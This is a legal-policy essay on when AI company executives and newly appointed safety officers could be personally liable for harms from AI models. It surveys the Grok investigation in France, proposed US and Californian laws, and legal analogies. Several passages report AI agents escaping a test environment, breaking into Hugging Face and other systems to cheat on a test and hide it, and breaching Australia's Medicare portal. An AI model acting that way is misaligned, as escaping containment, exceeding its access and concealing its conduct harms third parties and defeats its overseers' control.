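Neither Yaccarino nor Musk attended the interviews on 20 April, though the authorities said this would not delay the investigation, according to Euronews (2026). On 6 May prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which put independent judges in charge. They asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a step that can lead to a trial but is not a finding of guilt. If the two executives do not appear, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation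 into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Musk and X deny wrongdoing and call the case political. In late August Johanna Brousse, head of the cybercrime section at the Paris prosecutor's office, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, according to Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026).

Beccuau listed nine groups of suspected offences in May but did not match them to people. The request to investigate Yaccarino therefore does not show that prosecutors blame her for what Grok generated after she left. To blame her fairly for that, they would need to point to something from her time in office, such as a decision to build Grok into X without adequate safeguards. Her successor could face questions about the same images if they knew of the weakness and did not fix it, and one executive's liability would not rule out the other's.

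The phrase "at the time of the events" does not specify which events count. For the images, it could mean when Grok generated them or earlier, when someone decided how Grok would work. The first reading would exclude an executive who approved a dangerous design and then resigned, while the second would exclude a newcomer who left that design in place.

Yaccarino might also argue that she had the title of chief executive but not the power. The member of parliament's original complaint alleged that Musk had personally intervened in running the platform, and a new chief executive under a dominant owner can easily end up with little control. Her argument would resemble the powerlessness defence in American food and drug cases. The prosecutors showed their interest in who actually ran X by summoning Musk as de facto manager, but they also summoned Yaccarino, who held the title.

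In the United States, legal action over X's alleged failings has so far targeted companies. In March 2026 Brousse sent US authorities two reports about possible market manipulation, one to the SEC. Prosecutors suspected that the controversy over Grok's images was deliberately created to raise the value of Musk's companies before a share listing. Musk welcomed a report that US justice officials had refused to help the French. Libnanews' *Grok* reports that on 23 November Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and the businesses behind Grok, accusing them of presenting the chatbot as safe. It mentions no claim against an individual in either suit.

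### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The agents escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and at least one other company. The break-ins were part of an effort to cheat on the test and hide what they had done. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) describes an independent investigation that found about 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". Anthropic and Meta then disclosed break-ins by their own models.

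Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI over the break-in but partnered with it to repair the damage, which made commercial sense for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Fifteen states demanded records and tighter controls from OpenAI, and Alabama subpoenaed it on 24 August under consumer protection law. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents. The states directed these steps at the company, and none of these accounts mentions charges or a lawsuit against an OpenAI executive over the break-in.

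A lawsuit against an individual would have been difficult because the known damage was to computer systems, and courts mostly reserve this kind of liability for physical injury. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that courts that saw the technology as useful were also unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable. Without strict liability, claimants would have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. A safety officer who arrived after a model's release could still be careless about monitoring and safeguards, but not about the decision to release it.

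Axios also quotes Anat Lior, another law professor, who argues that courts can find fault without understanding exactly how an AI system works. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer that something was wrong. That argument is convincing against the manufacturer, but it is much less useful for showing which officer was at fault or whether the fault began before that officer joined.

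### Why hacking law is a poor fit

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who get into computers without permission. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Johnson (2026) points out in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that nobody at OpenAI asked the agents to break into anything. An AI agent is not a legal person, so prosecutors cannot charge it. They can normally convict a company only through a human who had the necessary guilty mind, and here there may not have been one.

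Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that reports of the incident would read like a criminal indictment with a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". His comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but the substitution also adds a person who knew what they were doing, which the incident lacked. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the US Department of Justice, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the statute as it stands.

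Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, disagrees. He argues that only the first company could say it did not know its agents might do this, and that after several incidents, another would be at least "knowing". On his view, a newcomer would be worse off than her predecessors because all the earlier incidents would already be on the public record when she took over.

I think this works better as an argument for negligence than for a hacking charge, because knowing that agents sometimes escape is different from knowing that a particular agent is inside someone else's computer. The case for a hacking charge becomes much stronger once an officer finds out about a specific intrusion. If a new safety officer learned on her first morning that agents still had access to another company's system, and let the test continue, prosecutors could argue that she knowingly allowed unauthorised access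 from then on.

Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, could be convicted of misprision (concealing a felony) only because human hackers had committed a felony. If an AI agent breaks into a system without any human intending it, and the law does not treat the break-in as a crime by anyone, a safety officer who hides it may not have committed misprision. She could still obstruct an official investigation by destroying records or giving false answers, and that offence would be her own even if the break-in happened before she joined.

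It is also unclear whether she would inherit an unmet duty to report the incident. Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new state AI laws arguably did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face break-in. If they are right, a later officer would have no missed report to correct. Members of Congress have since proposed stricter reporting rules, and others want new offences.

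### The Federal Trade Commission asks executives to testify

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving that anyone intended a break-in. Some experts Johnson interviewed suggested it could treat unauthorised hacks by AI agents as such a practice. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, reportedly asking for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. According to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

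A demand for testimony is not an accusation, and the FTC has not announced a finding against any of these executives. Such a demand could still matter to a newcomer, who may inherit an investigation into incidents that happened before she joined, as Sullivan did at Uber. A safety officer who joined Anthropic in September 2026 could not be responsible for its models' break-ins that summer. But if she testifies about them, she will be responsible for what she says, so she should separate what she has checked from what colleagues have told her.

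## Proposals to make AI executives personally liable

The lawsuits and investigations against AI executives rely on laws that predate frontier AI, but several people have since proposed new ones. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The act would make companies liable when their AI agents hack into computers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wrote the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, as a model bill that any state could adopt. Oldham's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (2026) is a draft law for California voters to pass directly. Slabe proposes a new crime that only companies could commit.

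| Proposal | Who could be liable | Fault | Defence | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of AI agents | Developers: no reasonable safeguards, though they knew or had reason to know the agent could hack | Reasonable safeguards | No appointment rule in published summaries |
| ARCH Act | Developers, including people with day-to-day managerial authority | None | Too remote from the harm | No appointment rule; contribution to the model counts |
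| California initiative | Directors, top executives, large owners and anyone with practical authority over safety | Knowingly authorising or failing to prevent a violation | None specific to executives | No appointment rule; pay forfeited for the "violation period" |
| Slabe's offence | Companies only | None for prosecutors to prove | Reasonable precautions, which the company must prove | Appointment irrelevant |

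### The senators' bill and the threat of prison

According to MeriTalk, the senators' bill would make operators liable for knowingly running an agent that "recklessly" causes hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to install reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. A developer that tests its own agents, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in, would probably also count as an operator.

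Prosecutors would only have to show that the developer had reason to know what its agent could do and lacked reasonable safeguards. They would no longer have to show that someone there knew about a particular intrusion. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable at a Senate hearing the day before the announcement. The bill does not go that far, because a developer with reasonable safeguards would have an answer to the charge.

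The word "recklessly" is awkward because recklessness means consciously taking an unjustified risk, and the law does not treat software as having a state of mind. The senators presumably mean a reckless operator. Hawley had written that users should be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

Hawley's preview was also narrower on developers. He wanted prosecutors to be able to charge companies that know their agents are capable of crimes and fail to build safeguards. According to MeriTalk's summary, the bill he announced two days later also covers developers that only had reason to know. He may have been simplifying in the preview, but the difference matters a great deal if the penalty is prison, because "reason to know" can describe someone who was only careless.

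Senator Murphy said the bill would force "the heads of big AI companies" to develop responsibly or "face prison time". Hawley has mostly talked about corporations, which cannot be imprisoned. Murphy could be right if the bill defines developers and operators to include the people who run them. Prosecutors might also use the ordinary rules on helping or causing someone else's crime, as they did against Joe Sullivan at Uber, but they would have to prove the executive's own wrongdoing. MeriTalk does not mention a clause like the rule in Park, under which officers are guilty because they had the authority to prevent the offence.

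On that description, a chief executive who overruled her engineers and released an agent she knew to be dangerous might well face prison, so Murphy's statement is plausible in her case. It looks exaggerated for an executive who merely headed a careless company, since she probably would not face prison.

If the bill does reach individuals, someone appointed in November 2026 would find it hard to deny that she had reason to know agents can hack, because the break-ins that summer were well publicised. She would have a better argument that she had not had time to build safeguards that take months, though a jury would have to decide whether it was reasonable to keep the agents running in the meantime.

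### The ARCH Act and executives hired after a release

The Future of Life Institute's bill, published in July 2026, would apply only to catastrophes in which an AI model kills at least 100 people, substantially injures 500, causes more than $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. Deaths and injuries can be totalled over twelve months and across all of one developer's models. The bill would not cover the lawsuits over individual ChatGPT users' deaths unless claimants could attribute 100 deaths in a year to OpenAI.

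Above that threshold, liability is strict. The bill classes the development of frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, so taking every reasonable precaution is no defence. A developer also cannot avoid liability by showing that its model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

The bill defines a frontier developer as anyone who conducted or directed a very large training run and "develops, maintains, or controls" a frontier model. The definition also covers anyone who controls such a developer through "day-to-day managerial authority" over the development, training, evaluation or release of models. The second part resembles the standard legal formula for parent companies and subsidiaries, and the drafters may have been thinking mainly of those. But the bill exempts individual board members who lack such authority, which would hardly be necessary if individuals could never be liable.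 A chief executive who runs model development therefore has reason to assume that the definition includes her.

Suppose a developer releases a model in March and a new chief executive takes over in June. In October the model causes an accident that kills 120 people. The new chief executive fits the definition because it is written in the present tense and she has managerial authority in October, even though she was not in charge in March.

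However, the bill limits liability to developers in the model's "chain of development", meaning those whose acts or omissions in designing, training, fine-tuning, modifying or releasing the model or a predecessor contributed to the capabilities or deployment settings that led to the harm. If the new chief executive has changed nothing since June, she has done none of this work.

The victims' lawyers might reply that the company and its managers form a single developer, so the company's acts in March count as hers. That seems wrong, because the bill treats each person with managerial authority as a separate developer. A better argument is that an omission in "modifying" includes failing to add a safeguard over the summer. But the bill does not create a duty to modify models after release, so a newcomer who leaves the model alone probably has the stronger case.

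That gives her an incentive not to update the model, even to make it safer. If she approves an update in August, she has modified the model and might enter the chain. An update that only made the model safer should not count, since it would not have contributed to the harm, but she might have to argue that in court after 120 deaths. Her lawyers might therefore advise her against approving any update.

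Her predecessor might also escape liability. He plainly contributed to the release, but by October he no longer has any authority at the company. The bill does not specify when a person must fit the definition of a developer. If the date is March, he is liable and she is not. If it is October, he falls outside the definition and she probably falls outside the chain, leaving only the company liable. The drafters could fix this by making the test who had managerial authority at the time of each act or omission.

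The rule is clearer for models that anyone can download. A developer who releases one is liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years. An executive who joins in the second year did not release the model and cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

A safety officer with authority over evaluation can count as a developer, but evaluation is not among the activities that put a developer in the chain of liability. An officer who only tests models might therefore be a developer and still not be liable, unless signing off on a release counts as part of releasing the model.

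An executive inside the chain could face ruinous claims because liability is joint and several. Victims can recover the full amount from any one of the liable developers, who must then seek contributions from the rest. The bill cancels contracts that make customers cover a developer's liability under it. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's terms hold business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, and the bill would limit terms like these. But the ban applies only to promises by people who are not frontier developers, so a frontier developer could still indemnify its own chief executive. She would then be in serious financial danger mainly if the catastrophe also bankrupted the company.

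### California initiative 25-0034

Alexander Oldham filed his initiative in December 2025 and amended it on 5 January 2026. He was then asking the state's attorney general for an official title and summary, which supporters need before they can collect voters' signatures. The initiative would create a state commission, funded by AI companies, to review their plans for preventing five kinds of harm, including job losses, safety risks and loss of human control.

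Oldham lists the individuals it covers much more explicitly than the Future of Life Institute does. A "covered executive" is any chief executive, president, chief technology officer, chief scientist or equivalent, any director or trustee, and anyone who owns more than 5 per cent of the company. It also includes anyone with practical authority over the development, safety or deployment of a covered system. This would cover a safety officer whatever her title, and avoid the kind of confusion there was over Tim Brown's position at SolarWinds. "Trustee" might also cover the people who run Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

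Under the initiative, covered executives who "knowingly authorize or fail to prevent violations" would owe up to $1 million per violation and their pay for the violation period. "Knowingly" more naturally applies to both verbs, which would make a director liable only for violations she knew about. If it applies only to "authorize", she could be liable for failing to prevent a violation she had never heard of, and the initiative does not let her argue in defence that she was powerless to prevent it. Adding "knowingly" before "fail" would remove the doubt.

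The initiative does not mention appointment dates. Suppose a company starts to violate its protection plan in January and a new safety officer arrives in June. She discovers the violation in September, and the company ends it in December. Unlike the British rule for senior bank managers, the Californian clause on executives does not mention breaches that continue. But it refers to a violation period, which suggests that violations can last, so a court would probably hold her responsible from September.

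On a literal reading, the clause would also make her forfeit everything she earned between June and December, although she knew nothing for the first three months. If the company had promoted her from a junior post, the forfeiture might include her old salary too. A court could limit the forfeiture to the months after she found out, but the clause does not require that.

The initiative also does not specify how hard an executive must try to end a violation. It has no defence for a safety officer who argued for ending one but was overruled. Its whistleblower rules might help her, because they forbid retaliation and provide 15 to 25 per cent of the penalties to anyone whose original information leads to penalties above $1 million. Reporting the violation to the commission would also be good evidence that she had tried to end it.

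Companies would have to name their covered executives when they register with the commission. This could help prove who held which post, though the registration rules set no deadline for adding people who join later.

The initiative would make three kinds of wilful conduct felonies, punishable by two to six years in prison: expanding an AI system's capabilities in breach of an emergency order, if that creates a substantial risk of catastrophe; lying to the commission about capabilities or safety mechanisms; and destroying or hiding evidence that the commission has ordered the company to keep. A newcomer would be guilty only through her own conduct, but that could include expanding a model released years before she arrived, in breach of an emergency order. The initiative's provisional definition of an expansion includes weakening a deployed model's safeguards and reaching more than five million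 new Californian users within six months.

People injured by AI would get little directly from the initiative. Residents could sue for a declaration or an order to stop an ongoing violation, but not for damages, and the penalties would go into a fund that pays for the commission.

### Crimes that only a company can commit

The offence Slabe proposes avoids the problem of appointment dates. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a statutory threshold, and that the company had developed and deployed the system, even if only internally. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe adapted the offence from a 2023 British law, under which a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud to benefit it, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

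Slabe considers a simpler idea from the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, who would treat an AI system like an employee. American law already holds companies responsible for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and for the company's benefit. Slabe objects that prosecutors would still need to find a guilty mind, and that the company would be guilty however good its safeguards were, whereas the trial under his own proposal would be about those safeguards.

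A company remains the same defendant when its chief executive changes. If a model released in March caused harm in October, prosecutors would not have to decide whether the executive who left in May or the one who arrived in June was to blame. The new executive's actions between June and October would still matter as part of the company's defence. After a conviction, a court could order the company to withdraw the model or run a supervised compliance programme, which might give a safety officer authority that her colleagues had refused her.

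A weakness of convicting the company is that its shareholders pay the fine, but Slabe argues that a conviction also puts officers' careers and reputations at risk. The dismissals at General Motors offer some support for this. However, they followed an internal inquiry and came more than a year before the company's settlement, so the threat of a corporate conviction may have had little to do with them.

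As a policy adviser in Australia, Slabe led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences, under which company officers face up to 25 years in prison if negligence causes a death. His AI proposal has no such penalty for officers.

Australia may now adopt an offence similar to his. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. A government review suggested making it a crime for a company to develop a model that "engages in harmful conduct" without taking reasonable steps to prevent the harm (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced on 10 November that the government would accept all the review's recommendations (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers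 to penalise companies*), but this does not commit Australia to the new crime, because the review recommended only that agencies consider options for criminal law reform.

Two academics quoted in Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* were cautious. Michael Duffy of Monash University welcomed the idea but expected it would be hard to prove fault and to show that a harm was foreseeable. Slabe's version partly addresses the difficulty of proving fault by making the company prove that it took precautions. Ed Santow of the University of Technology Sydney thought civil penalties would be much more useful. He compared them to workplace safety law, which reserves criminal charges for reckless disregard.

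Florida attorney general James Uthmeier's proposal also targets companies. If a chatbot took part in a crime, its maker could face fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitor or the suspension of its business, according to FOX 13's *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*. But Uthmeier has also sued Sam Altman personally, along with OpenAI, according to Dickinson Wright, and he told reporters that his investigators were examining what executives knew and intended. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

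### Executives who know the risks

Giorgos Tsetis co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair growth supplements, and has invested in Anthropic and xAI. Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, recalls that being legally responsible for the supplements kept him awake at night, made him worry about dangers that were not on any safety checklist, and meant that problems reached him early. He thinks fines on AI companies are too small to have this effect and that their leaders should be personally accountable too.

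His evidence is one founder's recollection, and he does not compare Nutrafol with companies whose leaders faced no such risk. His investments could bias him either way, because personal liability might burden the companies he has backed or, as he argues, help them win public trust.

Tsetis wants penalties for executives who release systems they know to be seriously risky, underfund their safety teams, ignore warnings or hide problems, but not for every failure. He leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal. His proposal is more lenient than Park, which does not require knowledge. A new chief executive would inherit her predecessor's safety budget, but she could fairly be judged on the first one she sets herself. It is harder to say whether she has ignored a warning that was sent to her predecessor and that she never read.

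The families suing Altman rely on existing law, so Tsetis overstates the gap when he writes that nothing yet holds AI leaders personally accountable. The Common Dreams opinion piece *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk, We Should Nail Them* argues that states could already prosecute executives if, for example, an AI system hacked a city's traffic controls and caused fatal crashes. That might be possible under general offences such as manslaughter. But prosecutors would have to prove that a particular executive had been reckless or grossly negligent, which is difficult when many people worked on a model and some joined after its release.

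The laws passed so far concentrate on companies. California enacted SB 53 in 2025, New York passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act the same year, and Illinois passed a law in 2026, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact to protect*. The California and New York laws place their main duties on developers, not on named officers. In the U.S. House of Representatives, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act*, which would set up federal oversight of frontier AI, with transparency reports, incident reporting and independent audits. Slabe supports it but argues that reporting rules cannot mark conduct as wrongful. The audits and incident reports would still add to the files that a new director or safety officer should read.

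An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), would instead shield frontier developers from some liability if they met certain safety requirements. A developer would count as complying if it agreed to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements or made a suitable agreement with a US federal agency. The Act would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

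A developer's immunity does not necessarily extend to executives or other employees sued for their own negligence. If the law blocked victims' claims against the company but not against its safety officer, she might be the only defendant left.

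## Whether AI developers should follow, limit or depart from these rules

Legislators who write rules for AI executives could follow the existing law on inherited harm, under which officers are liable mainly for what they do after taking office. They could limit that liability to reduce the legal risk for new appointees. Or they could depart from existing law and hold whoever has the post responsible, even for a predecessor's decision.

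A developer releases a model on 1 March and runs it on its own servers. In May its testers warn in a report that the model gives dangerous medical advice, and nobody acts on it. A new safety officer starts on 1 June at a salary of $100,000 a month and reads the report on 15 June. She has the authority to take the model offline but leaves it running until 31 October. People follow its advice and are hurt in April, on 5 June, in July and in October.

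### The four injuries under the earlier rules

The table shows whether she would be liable for each injury if the food, banking and drug laws also covered AI models.

| Rule | April | 5 June | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Californian negligence | No | Unlikely | Probably | Almost certainly |
| Park (food and drug crimes) | No | Possibly, with powerlessness as her only defence | Yes | Yes |
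| German duty to recall | No | Very unlikely | Probably | Almost certainly |
| Delaware duty of oversight | No | No | Only if she acted in bad faith | Only if she acted in bad faith, which is easier to show by then |
| British senior managers | No | Very unlikely | Probably | Almost certainly |
| Indian drug law | No | Unlikely | Probably | Probably |

None of these rules makes her liable for the April injury, which she could not have prevented. Her predecessor approved the release, so he might be liable for all four injuries.

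The rules differ most over 5 June, when she had been in the job for four days and had not seen the report. A Californian court would ask whether a careful safety officer would have found it by then, and the British regulator would ask whether she had started to assess what she had taken over. Both would probably excuse her. Under the strict reading of Park, her ignorance is irrelevant, and she would have to argue that nobody could have stopped the model in four days. That argument is weak if she could have switched it off on her first morning.

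By July she has known about the danger for two to six weeks. In the leather spray case, prosecutors had to show that a recall would have reached the dealers in time, but here they would only have to show that she could have taken the model offline on 16 June. She might reply that hospitals relied on it and shutting it down would have hurt other patients. That could excuse spending a few days blocking medical questions instead, but it does not excuse doing nothing until October.

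Under Indian law she may not count as in charge of the company's business, so prosecutors would probably have to prove that she consented to the offence or neglected her job. A Delaware claim against her would probably fail if she had sent the report to the board on 15 June. If the directors then chose to keep the model running, the shareholders would have a better claim against them.

Liability under some of the other laws does not depend on when anyone was hurt. A director's liability for a false share prospectus depends on the filing date. If the safety officer lied to a regulator about the April injury, she would commit her own offence, as Joe Sullivan did at Uber.

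### What she could owe under the Californian initiative

California initiative 25-0034 would have created financial liability for her inaction. Oldham withdrew it before it reached the ballot, according to Hackeling's *Initiative* (2026), a memo that the state's initiative coordinator sent to county election officials on 26 February. The calculation is therefore hypothetical, but the text is specific enough to calculate amounts from, and someone could file a similar measure.

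Suppose the initiative is in force and covers both the company and the model, and that keeping the model available breaches the company's protection plan from 1 March to 31 October. The safety officer has practical authority over safety but no bonus or shares. She would owe up to $1 million for each violation she knowingly failed to prevent, plus her pay during the violation period. *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026), the state's neutral summary by the Legislative Analyst's Office, likewise describes executives as liable for "certain knowing violations".

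| How a court counts | Penalty | Pay forfeited | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violation, with pay from the day she knew | $1 million | $450,000 | $1.45 million |
| One violation, with all her pay while it lasted | $1 million | $500,000 | $1.5 million |
| One violation for each injury after she knew | $2 million | $500,000 | $2.5 million |
| One violation for each day after she knew | $139 million | $500,000 | $139.5 million |

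The first two readings are the most natural. The initiative sets a daily penalty for filing reports late, so its drafter could have written one for executives but did not. Even $1.45 million is almost three times what she earned in the job. These amounts are maximums, and a court could order much less.

The forfeiture is odd because she could owe more for inheriting the model than her predecessor would for releasing it. Suppose he knew of the violation, earned the same salary and left on 31 May. He would owe up to $1.3 million, because only three months of his pay fall within the violation period. She could also cut her forfeiture to $100,000 or less by resigning at the end of June, even though that would not make patients safer.

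The company could owe far more. If it materially breaches its plan, the initiative allows a penalty of up to 15 per cent of its Californian revenue during the violation period. If it earned $1 billion in the state over those eight months, the maximum penalty would be $150 million.

### Following the existing rules

If the developer hosts the model, an officer who arrives three months after its release still controls most of the danger, so liability for her own conduct in office covers much of the potential harm.

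A case against the safety officer may also be easier to prove than one against the people who built the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that it is hard to trace harm from AI to a specific design choice, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risks. It adds that responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users. A victim suing the safety officer would not have to identify the engineer who made the mistake, but would need the May report, proof that she read it, and evidence that the danger it described caused the injury. If a different flaw hurt the October victim, the May report would not help much.

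The answer changes if the developer published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on 1 March. By June other people would be running copies that nobody could recall. The safety officer could stop distributing the model, release a safer version, warn users and ask hosting sites to remove the original. The July and October victims would have to show that one of these steps would have reached whoever ran the copy that harmed them, and they would usually fail.

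That seems fair to her. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, argues that where a person could not practicably have prevented a harm, holding them accountable deters nothing and may seem "unfair, performative, and ineffective". The paper is about the people on whose behalf AI agents act, but the reasoning also fits an officer who inherits published weights. The law therefore has to act on the people who decide to publish, because their successors will be able to do little.

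The Californian initiative partly followed this approach. A model would fall outside its main rules once the developer released the weights under an open licence, though the company would first have to assess the decision to release them. A newcomer would then owe nothing for leaving the copies in circulation. The exemption was flawed because a company could have taken a troublesome hosted model outside those rules by publishing it.

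### Limiting liability: what happens when a company buys a crime

In October 2023, the US Department of Justice announced a policy to protect companies that buy another business and find crimes there. The department did not want to "discourage companies with effective compliance programs" from buying companies with ineffective ones, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Announces Safe Harbor for Acquirers Who Disclose Pre-Acquisition Misconduct* (2023). The same concern applies to hiring, because a developer with a poor safety record most needs a good safety officer.

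Under the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors, as updated in March 2024, prosecutors should normally decline to charge a buyer that discovers misconduct while checking the business shortly before or after the purchase, if it meets certain conditions. The buyer generally has 180 days from the purchase to disclose the misconduct and a year to put it right, and must pay over any gains. The deal must have a genuine business purpose, so a sale arranged to escape accountability does not qualify. A buyer that misleads prosecutors about what it knew does not qualify either.

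White Deer, a private equity firm, was the first company to benefit. In 2020 it bought Unicat, a Texas business that sold chemical catalysts for oil refining and steel production. Unicat's previous owners had assured White Deer that the company complied with US sanctions, but its co-founder and chief executive, Mani Erfan, had arranged 23 illegal sales to customers in Iran, Venezuela and Cuba.

Unicat's new chief executive could not visit the American business until June 2021 because of the pandemic. During the visit he learned of a pending sale to an Iranian customer and cancelled it at once. The Justice Department's *In re White Deer Management LLC and In re Unicat Catalyst Technologies* recounts that White Deer hired lawyers to investigate and reported the crimes within about a month, before the investigation had finished. Erfan pleaded guilty in August 2024 and agreed to pay $1.6 million.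 In June 2025 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute White Deer. Unicat also avoided prosecution but forfeited about $3.3 million, the proceeds of the illegal sales.

White Deer probably missed the 180-day deadline, but prosecutors accepted the delay because of the pandemic and the work of combining two businesses. They apparently cared more about what the new management did once it learned of the wrongdoing. The new chief executive stopped the wrongdoing before investigating it, and AI developers should do the same with a dangerous model.

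The policy does not protect individuals. It rewards disclosure partly to help prosecutors convict the people responsible, as they did with Erfan. A version for safety officers would need legislation, and it should not copy the 180-day period. A period starting on 1 June would run until 28 November, by which time all four people in the example had been hurt.

The manual has an exception for this. A company that has evidence of ongoing or imminent harm must disclose it quickly, without waiting for the deadline. The May report is such evidence, so on the same principle the safety officer's protection would end soon after 15 June.

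### Grace periods, handover reviews and a duty to report

A grace period could excuse a new officer only for dangers she has not yet found out about. A 30-day period starting on 1 June would protect her from any claim over the 5 June injury. Once she read the report, the rest of the period would not protect her. A blanket 90-day exemption would be much worse, because it would cover the July injury even though she had known of the danger for weeks.

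Oldham's initiative would have given companies time to adjust, but would not have done the same for individuals, including newly appointed executives. A company that came within the rules because the commission changed its threshold would have had 90 days to comply. Residents or employees would have had to give notice and allow 30 days for a fix before suing over an ongoing violation.

A protected handover review would encourage her to look for problems. She might examine the models in her first month and send her findings to a regulator, knowing that nobody could use her written assessment as evidence against her. The protection should not cover the underlying test results. Under the Justice Department's manual, companies that want credit for cooperating with prosecutors can similarly keep their lawyers' advice confidential but must hand over the relevant facts. The same approach would protect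 her private view that the model was a disaster, but not the May report or the date she received it.

The most generous limit would be to require officers only to report. If the officer in the example sent the May report to the chief executive, the board and the regulator on 16 June, she would not be liable for anything that happened later. This limit suits an officer who has no power to withdraw a model. It is too lenient in the example, because she could have switched the model off herself and chose to write a memo instead.

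A duty to report also has to specify who receives the report. In March 2026 the US Department of Justice adopted a department-wide policy on when companies can avoid prosecution by disclosing their crimes. Disclosure made only to a regulator or a state government generally does not count, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. A safety officer who wrote to the wrong agency could lose her protection unless the law made an exception for honest mistakes.

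A company could abuse any of these limits by frequently replacing the people they protect. Suppose newcomers get a blanket 90-day exemption and the company replaces its safety officer on 1 September. Her successor would be protected until 30 November, so the October victim could not sue the person then in charge of safety. The company could repeat this every three months. Legislators could prevent this by refusing protection where the company made the appointment to escape accountability, as prosecutors do with purchases made for that purpose. A simpler rule would end the protection once the newcomer learns of the danger and require outgoing officers to pass on unresolved warnings.

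Willful ignorance is harder to prevent. If a new safety officer is liable only for what she knows, she is better off not opening the report. American criminal courts treat deliberately avoiding a fact as equivalent to knowing it, but prosecutors must show that the defendant strongly suspected the truth and took steps not to confirm it. The acquisition policy handles this better because it rewards only buyers that investigate and then disclose what they find. A safety officer who skipped the handover review should likewise get no grace period, so that she is judged by what a careful person would have discovered.

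### Liability that comes with the position

Some American laws impose costs on people because of the position they hold, regardless of who caused the problem. The best known is the 1980 federal pollution law usually called Superfund, which makes the current owner or operator of a contaminated site liable for cleaning it up, even if the pollution happened before they took over.

In *New York v. Shore Realty* (1985), a federal appeals court ruled on a company that had bought land on Long Island with about 700,000 gallons of hazardous chemicals on it. Shore Realty had not put them there, but it had to pay because it was the current owner. The court also held Donald LeoGrande, who ran the company, personally liable as an operator of the site. He had known about the chemicals before the purchase.

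In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court explained that to count as an operator, someone must manage or direct work specifically related to pollution, such as waste disposal. A title alone is not enough. By analogy, a safety officer with real control over a model might count as an operator, while a finance director would not.

Superfund differs from punishing an officer because it pays to clean up a danger that still exists and does not require a finding that the owner did anything wrong. It does not compensate people for their injuries, so a similar AI law would have made the developer in the example pay to withdraw or repair the model on 1 June but given the April victim nothing. A landowner can also bargain for a lower price because of the pollution, and keeps the cleaned site afterwards. The safety officer does not own the model, so the natural equivalent of the landowner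 is the company.

Congress later softened the rule for newcomers. Since 2002, a buyer can avoid liability for old pollution by making proper inquiries before the purchase and taking reasonable steps afterwards to stop any continuing leak. This exception brings a law famous for its strictness close to the British rule for bank managers.

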